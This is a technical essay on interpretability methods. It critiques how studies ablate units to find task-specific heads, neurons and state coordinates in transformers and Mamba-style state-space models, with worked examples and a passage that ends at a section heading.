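| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
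|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Share of an example's units that belong to the task's set (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Ablating the heads and blocks that EAP-IG selected for a different task hurt performance about as much as ablating those it selected for the task itself. The selected neurons were much more specific to their task, but the task's set included under 5% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example. Most of the neurons the model used on one addition problem were therefore used in fewer than half of the others.

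The result for heads and blocks seems to conflict with that of Bair and colleagues, who zeroed five heads in each of six Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 23 to 60 points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. They found similar patterns for writing code, swearing and rhyming, though some effects were smaller.

The difference probably comes from the feed-forward blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 feed-forward blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 units. With EAP-IG, between 20 and 24 of these were feed-forward blocks on average. Zeroing over 20 of the 26 blocks will ruin performance on almost any task, whichever task was used to select them. Bair and colleagues zeroed no feed-forward blocks and at most 1% of the heads, and they excluded heads that mattered for many tasks.

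A block can be essential to two tasks that depend on separate sets of its neurons. Suppose a block has 1,000 neurons, of which 20 matter for addition and a different 20 for grammar. Ablating the whole block harms both tasks, so they appear to use the same unit, but ablating either group of 20 neurons harms only one task. Similarly, two tasks can depend on the same polysemantic neuron but use different features that it represents.

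In Gemma 2 2B, SAE latents behaved much like neurons, although they might be expected to separate such mixtures. Li and Subramani measured an average gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons, though the sets of latents were about a tenth of the size. On the name-copying task, zeroing the 256 latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing the top 10% of latents for each example separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name differ between examples. A search that keeps only recurring units would therefore miss the latents that pick out the name.

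The scoring method also affects which units are selected. For the same task and model, the heads and blocks selected with EAP-IG and with RelP had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, whereas those selected with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 0.56 means little until one knows what two random sets would give. Suppose two experimenters each pick s units at random from n. Each unit in one set has a probability of s/n of being in the other, so the expected number of shared units is

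s × s/n = s²/n

The union then has about 2s − s²/n units. Dividing the first number by the second gives the Jaccard overlap to expect by chance:

J ≈ s / (2n − s)

The table shows this calculation for n = 768, the width of a small model. A published comparison of knowledge subspaces in Mamba uses sets of these two sizes.

| Size of each set | Expected number shared | Expected union | Expected Jaccard overlap |
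|---|---|---|---|
| 756 | 744.2 | 767.8 | 0.97 |
| 138 | 24.8 | 251.2 | 0.10 |

For sets of 756, an overlap of 0.97 is also the lowest possible value, because each set leaves out only 12 of the 768 units and at least 744 must be in both. An overlap of 0.97 is therefore no evidence of similarity beyond what the size of these sets forces, though it would be strong evidence for sets of 138. If the sets have different sizes s and t, the number of units they are expected to share by chance is st/n.

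In the largest model Han and colleagues studied, each set contains 2,523 of about 2.5 million neurons, so by the formula two random sets would share between two and three on average. The sets for tasks from different domains had an average Jaccard overlap of 2.9%, or roughly 140 shared neurons. The sets are mostly distinct, as Han and colleagues say, but they share over 50 times as many neurons as chance would produce.

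The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to be chosen. If both sets lie in the same quarter of the layers, the effective n is a quarter as large and the expected number of shared units is four times as high. The type of unit can matter even more. Two random choices of 22 from Gemma's 26 feed-forward blocks have an expected overlap of 22/(52 − 22) = 0.73, compared with 0.05 for two random tenths of all its heads and blocks. Much of the overlap between tasks among feed-forward blocks may therefore come from how many blocks each set contains. A good baseline draws random sets with the same number of units of each type from each layer.

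### Excluding general damage

The control needs more than one random set of equal size, because a single set's effect may be unusually large or small. If the task's units were no different from randomly chosen ones, the probability that disabling them would do more damage than disabling each of 19 random sets would be 1 in 20.

Li and Subramani draw their control from units outside the task's set and match it to that set in size and type. Such a control is impossible if the task's set contains more than half of the units of any one type. For example, if the set contains 22 of 26 feed-forward blocks, only four are left for the control. The experimenter must then select fewer units or allow the control to overlap with the task's set.

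Even a good random control can't rule out general damage, because a few units are essential to almost everything the model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disrupting as few as three neurons can ruin a large model. Bair and colleagues found heads with a similar role, which they call universal heads. Zeroing one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks. The model repeated sentences from its reasoning, and on one set of programming problems it always returned the same function for testing whether a number is prime.

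An experimenter who tested only mathematics would probably call this an arithmetic head. Comparing it with randomly chosen heads wouldn't reveal the mistake. Bair and colleagues list three universal heads among the model's 1,024, so a random set of five has only about a 1.5% chance of including one. Disabling nearly any random set would therefore do little damage, which would make the supposed arithmetic head look even more special.

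Testing the units on other tasks does correct it, but only if those tasks include related ones as well as distant ones. These invented results illustrate why. Each number is a fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units ablated | Arithmetic | Translation | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic set | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Translation set | 6 | 30 | 25 |
| Grammar set | 2 | 24 | 28 |
| Random set of equal size | 1 | 1 | 2 |

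The grammar column shows that the translation set damages grammar almost as much as translation. If the set were tested only on translation and arithmetic, where scores fall by 30 and 6 points, it would look specific to translation. By Li and Subramani's formula, the gap is 40 − (6 + 2)/2 = 36 points for arithmetic and 30 − (3 + 24)/2 = 16.5 for translation.

The table should be read both across and down. Each row compares the effects of one set of units on several tasks, but a task that breaks easily can distort this comparison. Each column compares the effects of several sets on one task, but a set that harms every task can distort that comparison. Han and colleagues report both comparisons.

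Falls in accuracy are also hard to compare between tasks with different original scores or chance levels. Gemma 2 2B answers the Boolean logic questions at about chance, so ablation can hardly lower its score, even if the task depends on the ablated units. A fall from 90% to 60% removes three-quarters of the performance above chance on a two-option test, but less than half on a four-option test. Dividing each fall by the original margin above chance makes the results easier to compare. The experimenter should also count how many outputs are valid answers, since ablation may stop a model from producing a valid answer without removing the information needed to choose the right one.

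### Choosing a replacement value

Han and colleagues compared three values for replacing a neuron's activation in Qwen2.5-32B: its activation on the altered question, zero, and its average activation over a body of text. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Activation from altered question | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
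| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

All three choices do more damage within the domain than outside it, so the neurons' specificity doesn't depend on the method, though the size of the effect does. Using an activation from the altered question removes information and also adds evidence for the wrong answer. The main figure for language, 20.4 points, comes from this kind of replacement. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing the information in the language neurons without adding wrong evidence lowers performance by 6 to 9 points.

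A study that replaces activations with an average should also state which text the average comes from. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every arithmetic question and 0 on all other text. Replacing its activation with the average over arithmetic questions changes nothing, because that average is 5. If arithmetic is rare in a general corpus, the average over that corpus is close to 0, so using it has nearly the same effect as zeroing the neuron. The general average therefore tests whether the model depends on the neuron's signal that the text is arithmetic, while the arithmetic average tests only whether the neuron helps to distinguish one arithmetic question from another.

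For average ablation, Li and Subramani took averages over altered versions of the target task's questions, separately for each position in the prompt. Their main results held. The average gap for neurons rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 30.7 with RelP, while the gap for heads and blocks remained small. Zero and average ablation agreed more closely for heads and blocks (correlation of 0.97) than for neurons (at least 0.80). Running both takes little compute, and a result that appears with only one of them needs an explanation.

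### Testing on new data

Choosing the units with the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose an experimenter zeroes each of 1,024 heads in turn and tests the model on 100 questions. Suppose also that all the heads are irrelevant to the task, but zeroing any one of them changes whether the model is right on about 10% of the questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The change in score then has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the largest drop in score among the 1,024 heads will be about 10 points. On new questions, the expected effect of zeroing that same head is zero.

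For this reason, Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples to select units and 200 others to measure every drop in accuracy. But new questions from the same dataset still share its format, so a second dataset for the same skill gives a stronger test. Bair and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of word problems, to select heads in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested those heads on plain arithmetic.

| Heads selected on | Tested on | Fall in accuracy, in points |
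|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 60.2 |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 37.2 |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 67.2 |

The heads clearly matter for more than one format, but those found in smaller models may not. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, one or two heads accounted for most of the drop in scores on tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Zeroing them also severely lowered scores on MMLU, which has the same multiple-choice format but covers ordinary academic subjects. Bair and colleagues suggest that these heads serve the multiple-choice format rather than any one subject.

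The units that a search finds can vary more than the damage from ablating them. With 100 evaluations on GSM8K, Bair and colleagues' method recovered on average only a third of the five heads that scored highest when ablated one at a time. Most of the damage came from two heads, which together lowered accuracy by 35 points, and the others had small effects. Another group had already found that one of the two attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, which is independent evidence that they do arithmetic. Repeating the search with different random seeds and reporting how often each unit appears would separate such heads from those with little effect. Sets of heads in Mamba-2 are also not unique.

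### Compensation by later layers

A unit can matter even if ablating it changes little. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer often caused a later layer to partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. This occurred in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, so the models had not been trained to work with missing units.

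Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer and a later head B adds 0.5. When the experimenter zeroes A, B's contribution rises to 2.0, so the score falls by only 0.5, from 2.5 to 2.0, even though A had been contributing 2.0. Zeroing both heads lowers the score by the full 2.5, but the losses from zeroing each one alone add up to only 1.0.

Self-repair is a problem for any method that assumes effects add up. If zeroing head A or head B alone does nothing but zeroing both lowers the score by 40 points, testing heads one at a time will miss them both. Zeroing random groups of heads works slightly better. If each run zeroes each head independently with a probability of 10%, a tenth of the runs that zero A will also zero B, so zeroing A appears to lower the score by 4 points on average. Bair and colleagues treat such interactions as noise, which is reasonable for finding heads with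 large separate effects but would understate the importance of a pair like A and B.

An experimenter can look for compensation by measuring each unit's direct contribution to the answer's score before ablating it, then comparing that contribution with the drop in score afterwards. If the contribution is much larger than the drop, later layers may be compensating, and the next step is to ablate the unit together with the later units whose output changed most. The final normalisation can also offset part of the drop without any later unit responding, because removing one contribution changes the factor by which the model rescales all the others. Repeating the ablation with that factor held at its original value shows how much of the apparent compensation comes from rescaling alone.

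## Choosing the counterpart of a neuron in a state-space model

The claim that a criterion transfers from transformers to state-space models may mean that researchers can run the procedure on the new architecture, that it measures the same property there, or that it yields the same findings.

In *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that ran on Mamba layers but measured the wrong thing. They studied a 12-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long videos and has both attention and Mamba layers. To save computation, they kept only the quarter of the video tokens that seemed most relevant to the question. In the attention layers, they judged relevance by the attention weight from the question's words to each video token. In the Mamba layers, they ranked tokens by a comparable weight, obtained by unrolling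 the layer's recurrence.

Using these weights in some of the Mamba layers lowered average accuracy on three tests from 62.0% to 53.9%. A token's weight in a Mamba layer includes a factor that shrinks as the state decays, so the ranking put recent tokens above relevant ones. Leaving this factor out gave an accuracy of 61.5%. The full weight correctly describes how much the layer's output takes from each token, but it is a poor guide to which tokens matter for the question.

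### Candidate units

Because a Mamba layer combines the jobs of attention and feed-forward blocks, no part of it corresponds to a neuron in every respect.

| Unit | What "inactive" would mean | What ablation removes | Closest transformer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Gated output stays near zero | The channel's contribution to the residual stream | Feed-forward neuron |
| Multiplicative gate | SiLU(z) stays near zero | The channel's output at that token, but not its state | Gate value of a SwiGLU neuron |
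| State coordinate | Its value times C stays near zero | Part of what the channels remember | One dimension of a head's keys and queries |
| Step size Δ | No clear meaning | Writing and forgetting, if Δ is set to 0 | None |
| Mamba-2 head | Its gated output vector stays short | The contributions of all its channels | Attention head |
| SAE latent | Exactly zero | One learned direction in the activations | SAE latent |

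A channel is most like a neuron when measured after the gate, where output contribution and ablation work much as they do for a neuron.

Intervening earlier in the layer has wider effects. In Mamba-1, the layer computes Δ, B and C from the values of all its channels after the convolution, so zeroing one channel at that point also changes how every other channel writes to and reads from its state. Mamba-2 avoids this side effect because, as Pitorro and Treviso note in *LATIM* (2025), it computes these quantities directly from the layer's input.

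Zeroing a channel's state doesn't zero its output either, because the channel also adds D x_t to the output, where x_t is the current input and D is a learned constant. Simpler accounts omit this term, but *GHOST*, a study of pruning in Mamba-2 (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026), includes it in its full equations.

The gate depends only on the current token's residual-stream vector and bypasses the convolution and the recurrence, so it is the best place to apply a criterion for token detectors. If a channel's gate is near zero everywhere except on "weather", the channel contributes only at that word, whatever its state holds. But a gate near zero at one token doesn't show that the channel is idle, because its state may hold information that affects the output at a later token.

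Researchers can count a layer's state coordinates separately for each channel or group them across channels. Each Mamba-1 channel has 16 coordinates, so counting them separately gives 24,576 per layer in Mamba-130M. But all the channels in a layer share B and C, so pruning studies usually treat the coordinates at the same position in every channel as one unit. This gives 16 units per layer in Mamba-1 and 128 in Mamba-2 1.3B.

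The step size Δ is the hardest candidate to classify as active or inactive. A channel with a small Δ on almost every token writes little to its state, but it may be holding information for a long time, since setting Δ to 0 freezes the state rather than emptying it.

Like an attention head, a Mamba-2 head moves a whole vector of values between tokens using one set of weights. But an attention head has its own queries, while all 64 heads in a layer of Mamba-2 1.3B share the same B and C. A head in that model can specialise only through its step size, decay rate, inputs and gates.

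SAE latents are the easiest to carry over, because both architectures have a residual stream on which to train the autoencoder.

### From the recurrence to attention weights

Ali and colleagues derive their hidden attention weights by writing out the recurrence. For one state coordinate that starts at zero, the first three states are

h_1 = Δ_1 B_1 x_1

h_2 = exp(Δ_2 A) Δ_1 B_1 x_1 + Δ_2 B_2 x_2

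h_3 = exp(Δ_3 A) exp(Δ_2 A) Δ_1 B_1 x_1 + exp(Δ_3 A) Δ_2 B_2 x_2 + Δ_3 B_3 x_3

Every later token multiplies an earlier token's contribution by another decay factor. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the output at token t is a weighted sum of the inputs x_s up to that point, with weights

α_ts = C_t exp(A (Δ_(s+1) + … + Δ_t)) Δ_s B_s

When s = t, the sum of step sizes is empty, so the exponential is 1. A channel with N coordinates sums N such terms for each pair of tokens. B acts as a key and C as a query, while the exponential gives the decay of the state since token s.

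Suppose a channel has two coordinates, with A = −1 for the first and −2 for the second. At the third token, C is 1 for the first coordinate and −1 for the second.

| Token s | Δ_s | B_s | Share left at token 3 | First coordinate's term | Second coordinate's term | Weight α_3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.368 and 0.135 | 0.368 | −0.135 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2 and 1 | 0.607 and 0.368 | −0.607 | −0.184 | −0.790 |
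| 3 | 0.5 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

For the channel in the table, one weight is negative and the three add up to 0.44. The usual attention thresholds rely on positive weights that add up to 1, so "more than 90% of the weight on the first token" has no clear meaning here. The entropy of the weights is also undefined, because a negative number has no real logarithm.

Unlike an attention head's weights, all of a Mamba channel's weights can be small at once, so the size of its output is a more direct sign of inactivity than each weight's share of the total. Dividing the absolute weights by their sum gives shares of about 11%, 39% and 49%. These shares would be the same if C were a thousand times smaller, even though the channel would then read almost nothing from its state.

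The raw weights don't provide a fixed scale in Mamba-1 either. Multiplying C and D by 10 throughout a layer and dividing the output matrix by 10 makes every hidden attention weight ten times as large but leaves the layer's output unchanged.

Hidden attention also leaves out parts of the layer. The convolution has already mixed the last few tokens into each x_s, and the gate acts on the result later. Pitorro and Treviso include the convolution, gate and output matrix in their weights. SiLU is nonlinear, so its output can't be divided exactly between tokens. For example, SiLU(1 − 1) is 0, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(−1) is about 0.46. They approximate the division by applying SiLU to each token's part separately.

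To test the weights, they trained models to copy a sequence, so that the correct source of every copied token was known. In Mamba-2, hidden attention alone identified the correct sources with an average precision of 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Including the other parts of the layer raised this to 0.86. In Mamba-1 the improvement was smaller, from 0.36 to at most 0.47. Hidden attention therefore shows only part of what a layer takes from each token.

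Gradient scores can also mean something different in Mamba. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) points out that multiplying an input by its gradient counts a gated output twice. If the SSM returns 2x and the gate returns 3x, the output is 6x², but the input times the gradient is x · 12x, or 12x². The same thing happens in a SwiGLU block, but in Mamba Δ, B and C also depend on the input, so the gradient includes the effect of changing the recurrence itself. The method treats Δ, B, C and half of the gated output as constants when it computes the gradient. In a Mamba-130M model that classified film reviews, the corrected scores added up to nearly the model's output, while the sum of the uncorrected scores was often far off.

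### Do single state coordinates mean anything?

In a transformer's feed-forward block, the nonlinearity makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it. A state coordinate is part of a linear recurrence, so its values might depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates for representing the same memory.

To see why, write the recurrence as h_t = F_t h_(t−1) + G_t x_t and y_t = C_t h_t, where F_t holds the decay factors and G_t = Δ_t B_t. Now replace the state with g_t = T h_t, where T is any invertible matrix. The new recurrence is

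g_t = (T F_t T⁻¹) g_(t−1) + (T G_t) x_t

y_t = (C_t T⁻¹) g_t

The outputs are identical, although every coordinate may have changed. Nazari and Rusch (2026) use this property in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* to ask which changes of basis a trained layer can absorb into its weights. If the layer can absorb any change of basis T, no coordinate has a meaning of its own.

In Mamba-1, F_t has to stay diagonal. If A has the diagonal entries −1 and −2, rotating the two coordinates by 45 degrees gives a matrix with −1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 or −0.5 elsewhere. Each coordinate would then feed into the other, which a Mamba-1 layer can't express. When all the diagonal entries of A differ, T can only reorder and rescale the coordinates, so each one can be identified by how fast it decays.

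The entries of A start out distinct, but training may bring some close together. For example, coordinates with A = −2 and A = −2.1 retain 13.5% and 12.2% of their content after the step sizes add up to 1. Mixing two such coordinates would change the output only slightly, so it is safer to treat them as a pair.

In Mamba-2, every coordinate in a head has the same decay rate, so F_t is a single number times the identity matrix, and T F_t T⁻¹ = F_t for every invertible T. The recurrence therefore does not favour any basis. If B and C were linear functions of the layer's input, their weights could absorb any such T, and individual coordinates would have no meaning of their own.

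In Mamba-2, B and C aren't linear functions of the input. According to the equations that Menezes and Kyrillidis give, each coordinate of B and C passes through its own short convolution and then through SiLU. Rotating the coordinates before SiLU generally gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. For example, replacing the values 2 and −2 with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, gives 0 and 2.67 if done before SiLU, but 1.08 and 1.41 if done afterwards. Nazari and Rusch make a similar point about the convolution alone, since a rotation would mix coordinates that have different filters.

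The coordinates of a Mamba-2 state are therefore not arbitrary, but a head may still store information along a direction that combines several of them. Suppose a head always writes with B = (0.7, 0.7) and reads with C = (0.7, 0.7). The two coordinates are then always equal, so the state varies in only one direction, and deleting either coordinate halves the output. A search for inactive coordinates would find none, although half of the state is unnecessary. A search for inactive subspaces would find the unused direction.

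Low-rank states of this kind are common in a related architecture, Gated DeltaNet, which clears what it has stored under a key before writing a new value there. In *SPARE*, Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026) studied a 1.3-billion-parameter version with 192 heads, each with a 256-by-256 state. For each head, they counted the directions needed to keep 95% of the state's squared size. The number was usually far below 256 and varied widely between heads.

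They then compressed the state to an eighth of its size in two ways, without retraining. When they kept selected coordinates, the model scored 23.4% on a four-option retrieval test, about what guessing would give. Their own method, which keeps selected directions, scored 56.8%, compared with 70.5% for the full model. The choice of basis explains only part of the gap between the two methods, because theirs also gives some heads more memory than others and compensates for weakened writing. The uneven division of memory alone added 14 to 23 points at the sizes they tested.

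Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, avoid choosing a basis altogether. They take the part of the attention-like matrix that connects earlier inputs to present and later outputs, and compute its rank. Suppose the contributions of the first two tokens to the next two outputs are

to y_3: 0.4 x_1 + 0.2 x_2

to y_4: 0.2 x_1 + 0.1 x_2

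Both are multiples of 2x_1 + x_2, so a single stored number is enough, even if the channel keeps 16. The rank gives the smallest possible state size exactly when the matrix is fixed. In Mamba the matrix changes with the text, so the rank is only a lower limit on the size of the state.

A matrix of real numbers almost never has exactly reduced rank, so the measure needs a rule for small singular values. One version counts the singular values above a threshold, which makes the result depend on scale again. Another divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p_m, then computes exp(−Σ p_m ln p_m). Singular values of 3 and 1 give 1.75, and multiplying both by 100 gives the same result. But this version can't be used to detect a nearly silent channel, because any matrix that isn't entirely zero scores at least 1.

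Parnichkun and colleagues trained small models on memory tasks and found that effective state-size correlated with accuracy. This measure estimates how much memory a layer uses, but it does not identify which coordinates an experimenter could remove.

### Measuring whether a state coordinate is used

The size of a state coordinate alone doesn't show whether the model uses it. In Mamba-1, B and C are linear functions of the channels' values, so one can multiply the weights that produce one coordinate of B by k and divide the matching weights for C by k. If the coordinate holds 0.02 and C is 5, it contributes 0.1 to the output. With k = 100, it holds 2 and C is 0.05, but the contribution is still 0.1. The rescaling test therefore rules out state magnitude as a measure, but not the product of state and C.

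SiLU prevents this exact rescaling in Mamba-2, but a large coordinate that the model never reads is still of no use. Menezes and Kyrillidis accordingly score each coordinate i by

score_i = √(average of h_i² C_i²)

where the average runs over tokens and over all the channels that share the coordinate. They compared this score with its two parts by pruning Mamba-2 1.3B, which has a perplexity of 13.17 on WikiText-2 when intact. The table shows the perplexity after pruning.

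| Share of coordinates removed | State times C | State only | C only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.24 | 13.26 | 13.37 | 13.52 |
| 50% | 14.23 | 14.56 | 16.16 | 17.77 |
| 90% | 25.07 | 2,158 | 33.12 | 64.21 |

State magnitude alone did almost as well as the product up to 50%, perhaps because Mamba-2 fixes the scale of B and C, but state magnitude failed completely at 90%. Ranking by the size of the weights that produce B and C gave a perplexity of 29.34 at 50%, worse than random. Across the model's 6,144 coordinates, these weight sizes did not correlate positively with measured use.

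The score still ignores the gate, so a coordinate can rank highly by contributing to channels whose gates are closed.

### Pruning by step size

Al Asif, Kashaniyan and colleagues (2025), in *PerfMamba*, use the step size to decide which state coordinates are inactive:

activity of coordinate s in layer l = average of Δ_t for s in l, over all tokens t

They ranked the coordinates of Mamba-2 130M by this measure and removed the lowest-ranked ones. With up to 30% removed, accuracy on four question sets fell by 0.7% on average, and the model ran at most 6% faster, with no gain at some text lengths. The largest gain in speed, 14%, required removing 90% of the coordinates.

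That much pruning lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, from 57% to 25%, which is about chance. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, which also has four options per question, barely changed. But it was 22% before pruning, no better than guessing, so this result is little evidence of what the pruned coordinates did.

A unit with low activity by this definition may still be useful, because units with a small Δ may be the ones that hold information longest. The measure also ignores A, which together with Δ determines how quickly a unit forgets. A unit with Δ = 0.1 and A = −10 and a unit with Δ = 1 and A = −1 both retain 37% of their state at each step, but the second scores ten times as high. The four question sets have short prompts, so they would be unlikely to reveal a loss of memory over long inputs.

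The definition also fits Mamba-2 badly because it requires a separate Δ for every state coordinate, and Mamba-2 has only one per head. Menezes and Kyrillidis point out that scores based on Δ can therefore rank heads but not the coordinates within them. Al Asif and colleagues describe dividing the coordinates into equal clusters, one per head, but the model's 128 coordinates don't divide evenly among its 24 heads.

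The experiments compared the pruned models with the full model but not with models pruned at random. In Mamba-2 1.3B, removing a random 30% of coordinates raised perplexity only from 13.17 to 15.04, a rise in loss of 0.13 nats. So a small rise in loss after moderate pruning is weak evidence that a criterion has found inactive units.

A single random set can also give a misleading comparison. When Menezes and Kyrillidis removed a random half of the coordinates from the 780M model, perplexity rose from 14.97 to 5,197. After the same procedure, perplexity was 23.71 in the next smaller model and 17.77 in the next larger one. The half removed from the 780M model may have included a few essential coordinates.

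### Spare capacity and inactivity

Retraining after pruning makes it even harder to tell whether the removed coordinates were inactive. Nazari and Rusch removed half of the key and query coordinates, which correspond to B and C, from Gated DeltaNet 1.3B and then trained it briefly. Choosing the coordinates at random gave a perplexity of 16.9 on WikiText-2, close to the 16.3 of their best selection method and the 16.8 of the original model. Since almost any half could be removed with little effect on perplexity after retraining, the removed coordinates can't all have been inactive beforehand, and changes in the rest of the model must have compensated for much of their loss.

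Without retraining, the choice of coordinates mattered more. Removing half of them from a Mamba-2 model with 7 billion parameters raised perplexity from 14.5 to 16.7 with the best method and to 25.7 with the worst. The best method also lowered average accuracy on other tasks from 64.4% to 59.9%.

Perplexity can hide a loss of memory even after retraining. Nazari and Rusch pruned Gated DeltaNet to half of its coordinates, using a method that keeps those with varied keys and queries. The pruned model found a fact hidden in a text of 4,096 tokens 61.9% of the time, compared with 81.3% before pruning. The coordinates that seemed spare on Wikipedia text had helped it recall specific facts. They ran the same test on Qwen3.5 9B, which combines similar recurrent layers with attention. Halving its recurrent states left its score at 100%, possibly because the attention layers could still look up the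 fact directly. A pruning test for unused state should therefore include recall over long texts, and a result from a hybrid model may not hold for a purely recurrent one.

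## Dead and specialised subspaces in Mamba

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, made the most direct attempt to apply the transformer criteria to an SSM. They searched Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small for dead units and for units that detect single tokens and phrases, causally affect the output, or hold facts. They also identified one layer of Mamba as a bottleneck, tried to relieve it by amplifying its activity, and redesigned the architecture to remove it. Both models represent each token by 768 numbers, but Mamba-130M has 24 layers and GPT-2 Small has 12.

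### What counts as a subspace

Mamba has no attention heads, so Mohan and colleagues start from the hidden attention that Ali and colleagues derived. They build their unit, the activation subspace, in four steps:

1. Unroll the recurrence to get a matrix of token-to-token weights for each channel.
2. Average these matrices into one matrix A, with a row and a column for each of the T tokens.
3. Average the entries in each row to get one weight per token, ω_t = (1/T) Σ_j A_tj.
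4. Multiply each token's hidden state h_t by its weight and add the results, which gives Σ_t ω_t h_t.

The result is a vector with as many coordinates as h_t. The paper's list of subspaces for a layer of Mamba-130M runs from 0 to 767, so each "subspace" is in effect a single coordinate of this vector. These 768 indices match the width of the residual stream, whereas the layer has 1,536 channels.

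That choice weakens the analogy with neurons, because no nonlinearity acts separately on each coordinate of the residual stream. In each GPT-2 layer, the same procedure also gives 768 coordinates, but it leaves out the 3,072 feed-forward neurons, the kind of unit for which Voita and colleagues designed their criteria.

The third step needs checking before anyone repeats the experiment. In this invented example, each row of weights corresponds to the token receiving information and each column to the token supplying it.

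| Token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Row average | Column average | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | – | – | 0.167 | 0.267 | (3, 0) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | 0.200 | 0.033 | (0, 6) |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.267 | (1, −1) |

Row averages give the vector (0.70, 1.00), while column averages give (1.07, −0.07). The second coordinate is the larger one with row averages but almost zero with column averages.

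Mohan and colleagues call ω a measure of token importance, which would fit column averages, because these show how much a given token contributes to the others. But their formula gives row averages if its indices follow the same order as those of their attention weights. In a transformer, every row of attention weights sums to 1, so ω_t would be 1/T for every token and the weighted sum would be a plain average. In Mamba, the row sums vary, so unless the code swaps rows and columns, the formula would give tokens different weights in Mamba but not in a transformer.

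The fourth step leaves one number per coordinate for a whole text, which can hide activity. If a coordinate is 5 on one token and −5 on the next, and both tokens have the same weight, the sum is zero. The sum also cannot show which token caused a response, so a search for token detectors has to keep the values for each token separate.

### Inactive coordinates

Mohan and colleagues find dead subspaces mainly in Mamba's early layers, and Voita and colleagues also found dead neurons in the early layers of OPT. But the two results use different definitions of "dead", because OPT's neurons output exact zeros, while a weighted sum of Mamba's hidden states almost never equals zero.

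The sparsity analysis measures how much each coordinate varies and summarises the layer with the Gini index, which is 0 when all coordinates vary equally and approaches 1 when a single coordinate has all the variance. It sets the cut-off for a sparse coordinate where the cumulative variance curve levels off, at 1.2 for Mamba and 1.5 for GPT-2. The share of sparse coordinates falls with depth from 60% to 15% in Mamba and from 55% to 15% in GPT-2.

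The Gini index can't exceed 1, so cut-offs of 1.2 and 1.5 must apply to something else, presumably the variance itself. Using a different cut-off for each model makes the 5-point difference in early layers hard to interpret. If the variances in a layer were spread evenly between 0 and 2.5, for example, 48% of coordinates would be below 1.2 and 60% below 1.5, a 12-point difference due only to the choice of cut-off.

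The fall with depth may also come partly from scale. According to the paper's statistics, variance in Mamba-130M averages about 2.0 over layers 0 to 18 and reaches 11.66 in layer 22. When all the variances in a layer grow, fewer stay below a fixed cut-off, even if their relative sizes don't change. The Gini index depends only on relative sizes. Four coordinates with variances of 0, 0, 0 and 4 have an index of 0.75, which stays the same if all four variances are multiplied by 100. Comparing the index between layers and models would therefore be safer than comparing shares below a cut-off.

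A low-variance coordinate isn't necessarily inactive, since even a constant one can affect every prediction. Mohan and colleagues report that 98.1% of features in Mamba are inactive, but these features are SAE latents, which are mostly zero by design.

### Token and phrase detectors

In GPT-2, coordinates that respond to particular tokens and short phrases follow much the same pattern across layers at every model size, but in Mamba the pattern changes with size. In larger Mamba models, token detection moves towards the middle layers, and sensitivity to phrases of two or three tokens also appears in later layers. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's recurrence, which they think builds up longer patterns gradually.

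Mamba's convolution could also produce phrase detectors without the recurrence. It covers the current token and the three before it, so a three-token phrase fits inside the first layer's window. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by clearing the recurrent state at every token while leaving the convolution in place. Detectors that still respond would not depend on gradual build-up in the recurrent state.

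If the shift to the middle layers is real, it differs from what Voita and colleagues saw in OPT, where larger models had more token detectors and most were in early layers. But their rule applied to neurons, so a fair test of whether the finding recurs would apply that rule to Mamba's gated channels, with a suitable activity threshold.

### Causal effects and the size of activations

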